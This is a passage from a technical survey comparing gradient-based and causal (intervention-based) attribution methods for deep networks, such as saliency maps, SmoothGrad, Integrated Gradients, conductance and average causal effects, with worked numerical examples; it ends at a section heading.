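# Causal and gradient-based attribution for deep networks: how they compare and where each fails

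## What an attribution claims, and how a derivative relates to an intervention

A deep neural network computes an output from many input numbers through layers of simple operations, too many for a person to follow. Attribution methods try to explain a single output. An attribution is a number that represents how much a feature or component contributed to that output. A feature is one coordinate or part of the input, such as a pixel, a table column or a token (a word or piece of a word). A component is an internal part of the network: a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) or an MLP layer (a block of fully connected neurons).

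Gradient-based methods compute an attribution from the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature or component. Causal methods set a feature or component to another value, run the network again and measure how the output changes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example of each. Simonyan and colleagues built saliency maps from the absolute value of the derivative at every pixel. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch across an image and recorded how the probability of the correct class varied with the patch's position.

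Users often read attributions as causal claims. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial study in which Liu and colleagues inferred that eligibility criteria with attributions near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for patient survival. Whether an attribution near zero supports that conclusion depends on what the attribution measures.

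Suppose a network reads a loan applicant's credit score, income and debts, and predicts a 0.30 probability of default. Saying that her credit score mattered could mean that a slightly higher score would have lowered the prediction, that a typical score in place of hers would have made it quite different, or that setting many applicants' scores to hers shifts their average prediction. One of these claims can be true for an applicant while another is false. For example, the output may be flat for all scores near hers, so that a few points more or less change nothing, while a typical score would have lowered the probability to 0.10.

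The output alone does not settle which reading is right. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe that an input with d features has d unknown scores but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many assignments fit. They add that importance is usually understood causally, meaning that removing an important feature should make the prediction drop sharply. But removal also introduces noise, they note, so it is hard to tell whether the missing feature or the noise caused the drop.

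Removal requires a substitute value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that people ordinarily assign blame to a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. A baseline, the reference input or value against which a contribution is measured, represents that absence. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the mean of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image.

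### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model computes each variable from its causes and from outside factors that the model does not explain. The function that computes a variable is called its mechanism. The intervention do(x = v) replaces the mechanism of x with the constant v and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The variables that depend on x are then recomputed.

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) shows that a feedforward network, in which signals run from input to output without loops, already has this form. This is because each neuron is a function of the neurons in the previous layer, and the input features get their values from outside the network. Substituting the hidden layers into one another, starting at the output, leaves a smaller model in which the output is a direct function of the input features.

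An intervention can set either a component of a network or an input feature. For example, let h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let y = 2h + x₂. The input (3, 1) gives h = 2 and y = 5. Under do(h = 0), y falls to 1, which is the direct contribution of x₂. Under do(x₂ = 0), that direct contribution falls to 0 but h rises to 3, so y rises to 6.

The engineer has every weight, so there is no hidden mechanism to estimate. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", which don't have the unobservable variables that usually make causal inference difficult. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) say that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but that vectors, activation functions and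 weight tensors give people no understanding.

An attribution, then, summarizes facts we already have, and it leaves out a lot. The 2021 paper describes a network that adds four numbers. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), one neuron holds 3 + 4, another holds 5 + 2, and the output is 14. Integrated Gradients (IG), which sums the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input, assigns 7 to each neuron. Setting either neuron to zero also changes the output by 7. Both results are correct, but neither shows that the two neurons use different inputs.

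The known mechanisms also begin only at the input layer, so nothing in the weights describes how an applicant came to have her credit score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat whatever determines the inputs as outside factors, which may influence several features at once, and assume that no input feature causes another.

### From a finite change to a derivative

The basic causal quantity for one input is the individual causal effect:

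effect of do(xᵢ = v) = f(x with feature i set to v) − f(x)

Now let the new value be xᵢ + ε and divide by the size of the change:

[f(x₁, …, xᵢ + ε, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)] / ε

As ε shrinks to zero, this ratio becomes, by definition, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state this connection under the assumption that input features do not cause one another. If x₂ were instead a function g(x₁), an intervention on x₁ would also change x₂, and the limit would be ∂f/∂x₁ + g′(x₁) · ∂f/∂x₂, which ordinary backpropagation through the network does not compute.

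A finite effect can also be computed from derivatives. As feature i moves from 0 to its actual value xᵢ with the others fixed, the output changes by xᵢ times the average partial derivative with respect to that feature along the way. Ancona and colleagues use this identity to rewrite occlusion, which replaces a feature with zero and measures the change in output, as a gradient formula. The gradient at x gives the derivative at only one end of that line, so it can be a poor estimate of the average. IG averages along a different line, on which all features move together. Geiger and colleagues interpret the derivative in IG's formula as a limiting individual causal effect and conclude that IG has an unambiguous causal interpretation.

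Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, reach the same relation from the side of evaluation. They choose a distribution of perturbations I and score an attribution vector Φ by the expected value of

(I · Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

which is small when the attributions predict how the output responds to the perturbations. If I changes a single feature by ε, the best possible Φ tends to the gradient as ε goes to zero. If I removes a single feature entirely, the best Φ, multiplied by the input, is the occlusion score. One criterion therefore selects the derivative or the ablation-style score according to how large an intervention the user has in mind.

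Some authors still deny that gradients are causal. Sarpong and Commey class all gradient-based methods as associational, relative to a chosen reference distribution, and hold that they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is hard to defend for the function by itself, since a plain gradient uses no reference distribution and the limit above is an intervention on the network's input. The objection is stronger when the question concerns the applicant. If she earns more, her credit score may rise too, and the weights contain no information about that. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also write that gradients fail to capture causal influence, although their own derivation makes the gradient a special case of an individual effect. They object to its scale and its dependence on the other features' values. The remaining dispute is about finite changes, averaging and interaction.

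Derivatives are still attractive because they take less computation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that intervening on a language model's components takes a separate forward pass for each one, while a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all of them. They also warn that gradient-based attribution can be an unreliable approximation of the interventions.

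### Where the answers coincide

For example, the function f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ outputs 16 at the input (2, 5). The table shows each feature's contribution as the output at its actual value minus the output at its alternative value, so that the signs match. The last row assumes that both features have mean 1 in the data.

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative | 3 | 2 |
| Effect of the actual value against 0 | 6 | 10 |
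| Effect of the actual value against 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Average over data, feature set to its actual value, minus the mean output | 3 | 8 |

Every row below the first is the coefficient multiplied by the distance between the actual value and the reference. Once the baseline is fixed, the derivative therefore gives all the information an intervention could. The two still rank the inputs differently, because x₁ has the larger derivative but x₂ has the larger contribution. Ancona and colleagues call derivatives local scores and contributions global scores. They illustrate the difference with a forecast of capital, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are now the amounts put into two investments. An extra unit in the second investment adds ten to the forecast, but if the investor put almost nothing there, that investment accounts for little of the total.

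*Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) extends an equivalence proof by Ancona and colleagues to cover saliency maps, IG, the rule-based methods DeepLIFT and LRP, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. All of these methods agree when the model behaves linearly. SmoothGrad agrees because the average of a constant gradient is that same gradient. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, attributions give reliable answers about how a model would respond to a change when the model is linear or the change is infinitesimally small.

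*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also provides some experimental support. Its researchers moved each input coordinate of a trained transformer by one standard deviation and compared the average effect on its predictions with gradient-based scores. The two correlated strongly on linear and nonlinear data, and more closely on the linear data, which the paper attributes to the model having learned the linear structure more accurately. That may be so, but one standard deviation is a finite step, so the effect could differ from the gradient-based score even if the model had learned a nonlinear function perfectly.

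### Where they part

Curvature is the simplest reason a derivative and an intervention can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, but resetting x to the baseline of 0 changes the output by 1. Such flat regions are called saturation.

When features interact, the effect of one depends on the value of another. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (5, 1000), the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1000 and 5. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this a failure because they think x₂ contributes more. But the function doesn't support that ranking, since setting either factor to zero removes the whole 5000 and doubling either doubles it. The example does show that the derivative with respect to x₁ is just the value of x₂. An individual effect of x₁ also depends on x₂, which is why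 Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer the average causal effect, an expectation over the other features.

Interventions on one feature at a time also count shared effects more than once. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that when occlusion covers a patch of pixels, the score includes every interaction that involves any pixel in the patch. In the product, each factor therefore gets the full 5000. The methods also disagree on the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, so occlusion gives 1 to each. IG gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley value, which averages over all orders of switching features from baseline to input, gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, concede that a preference between IG and the Shapley value is somewhat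 subjective.

Gradients and single-feature interventions both miss the contribution of redundant features. For example, f(x) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) has zero gradient at (1, 1), and setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other suffices. Only a joint intervention reveals their contribution, since setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of n components would need one forward pass for every subset, or 2ⁿ in all.

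Dependence between features complicates attribution even for the linear model. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of leaving a feature out. One replaces it with values from a reference distribution, regardless of the remaining features, and the other uses the values that usually accompany those features in the data. The results are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Suppose that in the data x₂ rises by one unit on average for each unit of x₁. Then 3x₁ + 2x₂ rises by 3 when we set x₁ one unit higher, but is 5 higher on average when we only observe an x₁ that is one unit higher.

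### The axioms, and three meanings of "sensitivity"

Because there is no measured ground truth to check attributions against, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have. Completeness requires the attributions of all features to sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Sensitivity requires a non-zero attribution for a feature if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. A companion axiom, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also calls dummy, requires a zero attribution for any feature that never affects the output. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that return the same output on every input, even if they are built differently.

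The Sensitivity axiom concerns a finite intervention, and the plain gradient violates it on the saturating function above. Completeness has no such causal reading. In the product example, removing one feature at a time gives scores that sum to 10,000 when the output changed by 5000, yet both effects are real. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore treat completeness as irrelevant to causal strength. Bilodeau and colleagues go further and argue that requiring a meaningful sum generally fits poorly with questions about what the model would do if a feature changed. Implementation invariance suits features better than components. The sum of four numbers could pass through one neuron instead of two, and that neuron's score would have no counterpart in the two-neuron version. Wang and colleagues regard the axioms as desirable and even necessary, but caution that satisfying them may not make an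 explanation useful.

The word "sensitivity" has two other meanings in this literature, both unrelated to the axiom. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in an attribution vector when the input moves within a small radius r. A low value is desirable, and "stability" is a clearer name for the property. A method can satisfy the Sensitivity axiom and still be unstable. Stability alone doesn't make a method useful, since a method that returns the same vector for every input is perfectly stable. Bilodeau and colleagues use "sensitivity" as statisticians do, to mean the true-positive rate of a hypothesis test. In their setup, a user looks at an attribution and decides whether to reject a hypothesis about the model, such as that the output ignores a watermark on an X-ray. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects the hypothesis when the alternative holds.

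## Gradients and path integrals for features and neurons

### The plain gradient and gradient times input

The weights of a linear model explain it completely. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this idea to image classifiers. Near a given image x₀, they approximated the score f of one class with a linear function, the first-order Taylor expansion:

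f(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀

The vector w is the gradient. In a colour image, each pixel has three entries in w, for red, green and blue, and the pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value among them. One backward pass computes the whole saliency map.

Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether salient pixels lie on the object. They gave a colour segmentation algorithm the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object, then entered the box around the resulting region in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on class labels, not object locations. So the gradient contains information about where an object is, but a map that locates the object can still give a wrong estimate of how much the output depends on each pixel.

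Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value turns the local score into a contribution, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is exact for a linear model and requires no extra gradient computation. The resulting maps look sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the input image. A black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

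Gradient times input is also exact for deep ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside the layers). In these networks, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to x and the contributions sum to f(x). This can fail when there are bias terms. For example, the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 at x = 2, but gradient times input gives 2 · 0 = 0. It can also fail when the gradient is small but not zero. Sarpong and Commey give the smooth example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a derivative of only 0.034 at 1.

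### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered seemingly at random. To find the cause, Smilkov and colleagues moved gradually from an image to a visually indistinguishable copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. They conjectured that much of the noise is meaningless local variation, since nothing in ordinary training makes derivatives vary smoothly. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

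With n noisy copies of the input, the SmoothGrad average is:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

SmoothGrad takes n backward passes, one for each noisy copy of the input x. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond n = 50, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about that number. As n grows, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of f, whose value at x is the mean output over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad therefore still measures the effect of an intervention, a tiny change to a feature, averaged over noisy inputs.

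The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or IG. They recommended a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, but the best level varied by image. *SAM* (2020) found large differences between maps at σ = 0.2 and maps at 0.1 and 0.3. For an ordinary ResNet (a standard image classifier), the maps became noisier as σ increased, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a wider average filters out noise.

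SmoothGrad also does little to fix saturation. Suppose x in the ReLU example ranges from 0 to 2, so that 20% noise means σ = 0.4. At x = 2 the derivative is non-zero only when the noise pushes x below 1, which is 2.5 standard deviations away. The average gradient is then about 0.006.

### Integrated Gradients

IG averages over a much longer distance. For an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

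IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input.

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 1/2, so IG gives 2 · 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1.

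This is an instance of completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output as the input moves along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the IG attributions sum to g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The isolated kinks in a ReLU network, where the derivative doesn't exist, don't affect the result.

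In practice a sum over m steps replaces the integral:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Approximating the integral with m steps takes m gradient evaluations, however many features there are. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though they used 100 to 1000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. In Sarpong and Commey's example, one step is gradient times input and gives 0.034, twenty steps give 0.874, and a hundred give 0.969. The true value is 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. This check is useful, but errors in individual features can cancel in the sum.

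The scores can expose faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. They noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. This happened because the architecture didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute equally.

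### The baseline and the path decide the answer

IG has two free choices, and both can change the result completely. At x = 2, the saturating function's attribution is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1, and all three results satisfy completeness.

With many features, IG gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). A black pixel therefore gets zero attribution with a black baseline, whatever its gradient. Gradient times input has the same problem when black is encoded as 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if a classifier correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background, the gradient-times-input map never highlights the ball. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) shows the effect in a photograph of a Doberman, where IG with a black baseline ignores the dark pixels on the dog and gives attribution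 to the white background.

The zero comes from the baseline, not the integral, because a black baseline makes black mean "absent". An occlusion test with a black patch also gives zero, since replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. In the same way, if the baseline is an average loan applicant, an applicant with an average credit score gets zero attribution for that score, even if it strongly affects the model's output.

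Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. They add that the baseline should contain no signal, because a tiny adversarial change to a picture of a microscope can also bring its elephant score to zero, and the attributions may then reflect the manipulated picture. A black image and an image of pure noise both meet the no-signal requirement, and their advice is no help in choosing between them. Zhuo and Ge report no consensus in the field on the best baseline.

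The choice of path matters because features interact. The derivation of completeness works for any smooth path γ from baseline to input, and the general formula is

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂γᵢ (γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα

For the product x₁x₂ at (5, 1000) with baseline (0, 0), the straight path gives 2500 to each feature. A path that first raises x₁ and then x₂ gives all 5000 to x₂, because x₁ changes while x₂ is still 0. The opposite order gives all 5000 to x₁.

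Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path with two results. The first comes from Friedman's work on cost sharing, the economic problem of dividing a project's cost among its users. It shows that only path methods and averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, always satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, the dummy axiom and linearity. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. The second result is that the straight path is the only single path that always treats symmetric features equally. If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions. This is a good reason to prefer the straight path when nothing else distinguishes the features, but it doesn't ensure that the network behaves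 sensibly along that path.

Many points on the straight path may be unlike anything in the training data. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which a camera could have taken, but the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. Text models represent each word by a vector called an embedding, and a point halfway between the zero vector and a word's embedding generally doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that the Shapley value, which mixes features from the input and the baseline, could produce artifacts when the combinations are unfamiliar. The same objection applies to the straight path, since training gives little reason to trust the gradients at unfamiliar points.

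Noise also accumulates along the path. When the path crosses a saturated region, the output hardly changes, so the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ must sum to nearly zero there, but individual terms can still be large. One pixel can collect +0.4 and another −0.4, and both appear in the map although the output didn't change. Zhuo and Ge identify saturated regions as a main source of noise in IG. Using more steps in the sum would not help, because the exact integral contains the same terms.

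### Other baselines and other paths

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a sample of training examples and averages the IG attributions over them. Because completeness holds for each baseline, the averaged attributions sum to f(x) minus the mean output over the baselines, so they account for how the output differs from a typical output. A black pixel usually gets a non-zero score, because most training images aren't black at that point. The method doesn't have to take much more computation than IG, since each sample can be one random baseline and one random point on the line between it and the input. Zhuo and Ge object that random training images have no relation to the image under study, so irrelevant differences between them add noise.

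Other methods change the path. According to Zhuo and Ge, Guided IG keeps the zero baseline but moves the features with the smallest partial derivatives first. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, point out that a straight path introduces all features at once. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between baseline and input into patterns ordered by size, then add the largest patterns first, so the broad structure of the image appears before the fine detail. They report cleaner maps and better scores than existing path methods on several image datasets.

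IG² changes the baseline and the path together, using the network itself:

1. Choose a reference image from another class. For a handwritten 5, this could be a 6.
2. Starting from the input, take small gradient steps that bring the network's internal representation (the activations of its second-to-last layer) closer to that of the reference.
3. Use the last point reached as the baseline, and the points visited as the path.
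4. Accumulate the gradient of the original class score along this path.

Each step's attribution is thus the product of two gradients. One measures how the class score responds to a feature, and the other how far that feature moves the representation toward the other class. Background pixels that do little to distinguish a 5 from a 6 barely change, so they accumulate little noise. Zhuo and Ge report better attributions than earlier methods on data ranging from ImageNet photographs to images of defects on silicon wafers.

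These gains make the attributions harder to interpret. They now explain why the network classified the input as a 5 by comparing it with this particular 6, and another reference could give a different explanation. The search in step 2 also resembles the way attackers construct adversarial examples, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned against using such examples as baselines. Because the path depends on the second-to-last layer, two networks with identical outputs but different internal representations can get different attributions. This conflicts with implementation invariance, even though every path method satisfies that axiom once the path is fixed.

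### Two recent repairs for noisy gradients

In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) keep the straight path but draw baselines at random from points along it, then average the resulting IG scores. The gradient at position α counts only when the random baseline comes before α. With uniform sampling this happens with probability α, so the method is equivalent to ordinary IG with each gradient weighted by α. They prove that the method is equivalent to a weighted IG for any sampling distribution, and calculate that uniform sampling reduces the variance of the attributions to 1/3 of its value under ordinary IG. This matches ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3, the result when noise is independent from one point to the next.

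The weights also shrink the signal. For a linear function, the attribution falls to half its IG value, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to about 58%, so the relative noise increases slightly. The saturation problem also partly returns. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the weighted score is 1/4, compared with 1 for IG, because the largest weights fall near the input, where the function is flat. Kamalov and colleagues list linearity and implementation invariance among the axioms their method preserves, but it can't preserve completeness relative to the original baseline because its scores sum to f(x) minus the average output along the path.

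In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) trace the noise to the backward pass. At each ReLU, backpropagation multiplies the signal by 1 if the neuron's input z is positive and by 0 if it is negative, so a tiny change in the image can switch whole parts of the map on or off. They replace this hard gate with a soft one, for example Φ(z/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ controls the softness. They also soften max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values. The forward pass is unchanged, so the network's predictions stay the same. The soft gate is the average of the hard gate when z has normally distributed noise, so a single backward pass has an effect similar to averaging SmoothGrad's many samples. This assumes that the inputs to different neurons vary independently.

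They tested the change on 1000 ImageNet images with three classifiers, four attribution procedures and five metrics. The soft gates did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and the ordinary gradient in 7, while the other 7 were inconclusive. On a ResNet50, the soft gates reduced the gradient's mean infidelity (the prediction error that Yeh and colleagues defined) from 83.3 to 6.0, compared with about 67 for both SmoothGrad and IG. The soft gates also reduced max-sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.12.

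Both measures improve substantially, but part of the gap in infidelity may come from the metric. It uses finite perturbations, and the plain gradient is the best predictor only for infinitesimal ones. The soft version is also not the derivative of the network people use, so it can't be interpreted as the limit of an intervention on that network. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and the results were less consistent for the one transformer among them, where the soft version did worse in 5 of 20 comparisons.

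### From features to neurons

The gradient with respect to a hidden neuron y gives the effect of a tiny change in its activation, with the same weaknesses as the gradient for a feature. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended IG to neurons with a measure called conductance, the part of the IG attribution that flows through y. They split each feature's gradient by the chain rule into the parts that pass through each neuron of a layer, kept the part for y and summed over the features:

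Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this simplifies. As the input moves along the line, the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ over all features is just the rate at which y itself changes. Therefore

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂y · dy/dα dα ≈ Σₖ ∂f/∂y (at step k) · (yₖ − yₖ₋₁)

Conductance is thus a path integral in the hidden layer, taken along the sequence of activations the layer goes through. The conductances of all neurons in a layer sum to f(x) − f(x′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* notes that the same approach extends to groups of neurons and to sequences of neurons across several layers.

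Unlike the gradient at the neuron, conductance uses derivatives from the whole path and multiplies each by the neuron's own change. Internal influence, a measure by Leino and colleagues, averages ∂f/∂y along the path without multiplying by the neuron's change. The table compares the measures on three small networks in the style of Dhamdhere and colleagues' examples, all with baseline x = 0. In each, y is the only neuron in its layer, so it should get the whole change in output.

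| Network and input | Change in output | Gradient at y | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x, f = min(y, 1), x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| y = x, f = ReLU(y − 1), x = 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| y = −x, f = y, x = 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first network saturates, so the gradient misses the neuron's effect. In the second, the output stays at 0 until y reaches 1, and gradient times activation overestimates the effect because it applies the final slope to the whole change in y. In the third, internal influence has the wrong sign because it doesn't account for the decrease in y.

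Results on real networks are less clear. For each of 100 ImageNet images, Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off the ten filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) with the highest conductance, one at a time, and measured the drop in the class score. The drops correlated at 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence and 0.92 with gradient times activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the higher correlation for gradient times activation an artifact, because switching off a single filter is close to computing a discrete gradient. But that is no reason to discount it if the goal is to predict the effect of switching off a filter. Gradient times activation also estimates the effect of setting a filter to zero, as the test did, while conductance uses the filter's activation on a black image as its reference.

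Conductance was better at finding sets of filters that jointly affect the prediction. Switching off high-conductance filters changed the predicted class after 3.7 filters on average, out of 5484 in the network. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a few selected filters to see which measure finds filters informative about a whole class. With five filters, average accuracy over four tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient times activation. With twenty, it was 88% and 84%.

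Shrikumar and colleagues removed the mismatch in references. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image, reset them to the black-image activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the mean error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the gradient times the difference from the reference; in the second, it was 255.5 and 255.3. Conductance, which uses a path integral, was no more accurate, and it took 564 seconds with ten steps, against 14 seconds for the simpler product. The researchers measured the output before the softmax (the final step, which turns scores into probabilities) to avoid saturation, so they warn against generalizing. They expect the simpler product to fail where the output saturates.

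### Integrated Gradients between hidden layers

Conductance follows the curve that the hidden activations trace as the input moves in a straight line. An alternative is to follow a straight line in the hidden layer, from its baseline activations to its actual ones. The two methods can give different attributions. Suppose x rises from 0 to 1, the hidden neurons are h₁ = x and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), and the output is h₁h₂. Both neurons rise from 0 to 1, so the straight line in the hidden layer gives 1/2 to each. Conductance gives 1/4 to h₁ and 3/4 to h₂, because half of h₁'s increase happens while h₂ is still 0.

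Some interpretability researchers use IG, the straight-path version, to measure how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. They argue that a layer's activation vector can be described using many sets of axes, and that if no set is special, an attribution method should behave sensibly under all of them. If one axis points from the baseline to the actual activation vector, the two don't differ along the other axes, so those axes should get zero attribution. IG gives them zero for every function because a straight path never moves along them. Any curved path moves along at least one of them, which produces a non-zero score for some functions. IG is the only method that satisfies both this requirement and Friedman's four conditions.

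Critics of path integrals see no reason to care about the derivative near the baseline, and they don't think attributions need to satisfy completeness, because no sensible method can. Defenders reply that scores without a fixed total aren't properly normalized and hardly count as attributions. The product x₁x₂ supports the critics, since any method that divides the credit between the two factors hides the full effect of each.

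Critics also question how much compute integrated gradients (IG) requires. Ablation takes less compute for a single connection, since IG needs a backward pass for every integration step. IG compares better when a layer has many features.

Two problems remain even for those who accept the argument. First, using each layer's mean activation as the baseline, which seems natural, stops attributions from adding up consistently from layer to layer, because feeding one layer's mean through the network generally doesn't produce the next layer's mean. Second, the coordinate requirement makes the result for a single input trivial, because the only direction that matters is that of the activation vector itself. Finding directions that the network reuses requires many inputs. Positive and negative attributions would cancel in a plain average, so the researchers combine them by root mean square. The combined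 scores do not satisfy completeness, one of the axioms that singled out IG.

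## Average causal effects of input features

Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider it a bias when a feature's score depends on the values of the other features in the input, so they average over the data. Their attribution, the average causal effect (ACE), is the mean output after intervening on one feature, minus a reference level.

### Definition

Suppose we want the effect of a credit score of 620 in the loan network. We replace every applicant's credit score in the training data with 620, leave the other features alone, run the network on each applicant and average the outputs. This average is the interventional expectation E[y | do(xᵢ = v)]. The ACE subtracts the mean of the same quantity over all the values v′ that the feature could take:

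ACE(xᵢ = v) = E[y | do(xᵢ = v)] − average over v′ of E[y | do(xᵢ = v′)]

If the mean prediction is 0.34 when every score is set to 620 and 0.22 when averaged over all possible scores, the ACE of a score of 620 is 0.12.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues draw v′ uniformly between the feature's lowest and highest values, because this assumes the least about how someone might intervene. They also allow another distribution or a single reference value if the user knows more. The choice can matter a lot. If incomes in the data range up to ten million, uniform draws are mostly incomes that almost no applicant has.

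Plotting the ACE against v gives a curve that describes the feature across the whole dataset. The curve's height at one applicant's value is the feature's score for her prediction. Apart from the subtracted constant, the curve is what statisticians call a partial dependence plot, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that no other attribution method offers such a global view.

The difference between two points on an ACE curve is the change in the mean prediction when everyone's value for the feature moves from one to the other. Attribution scores usually don't support this reading. Sarpong and Commey list mistaken claims from published papers, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score. Even with an ACE curve, the change applies to the model's predictions and need not hold for actual defaults.

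### The product example

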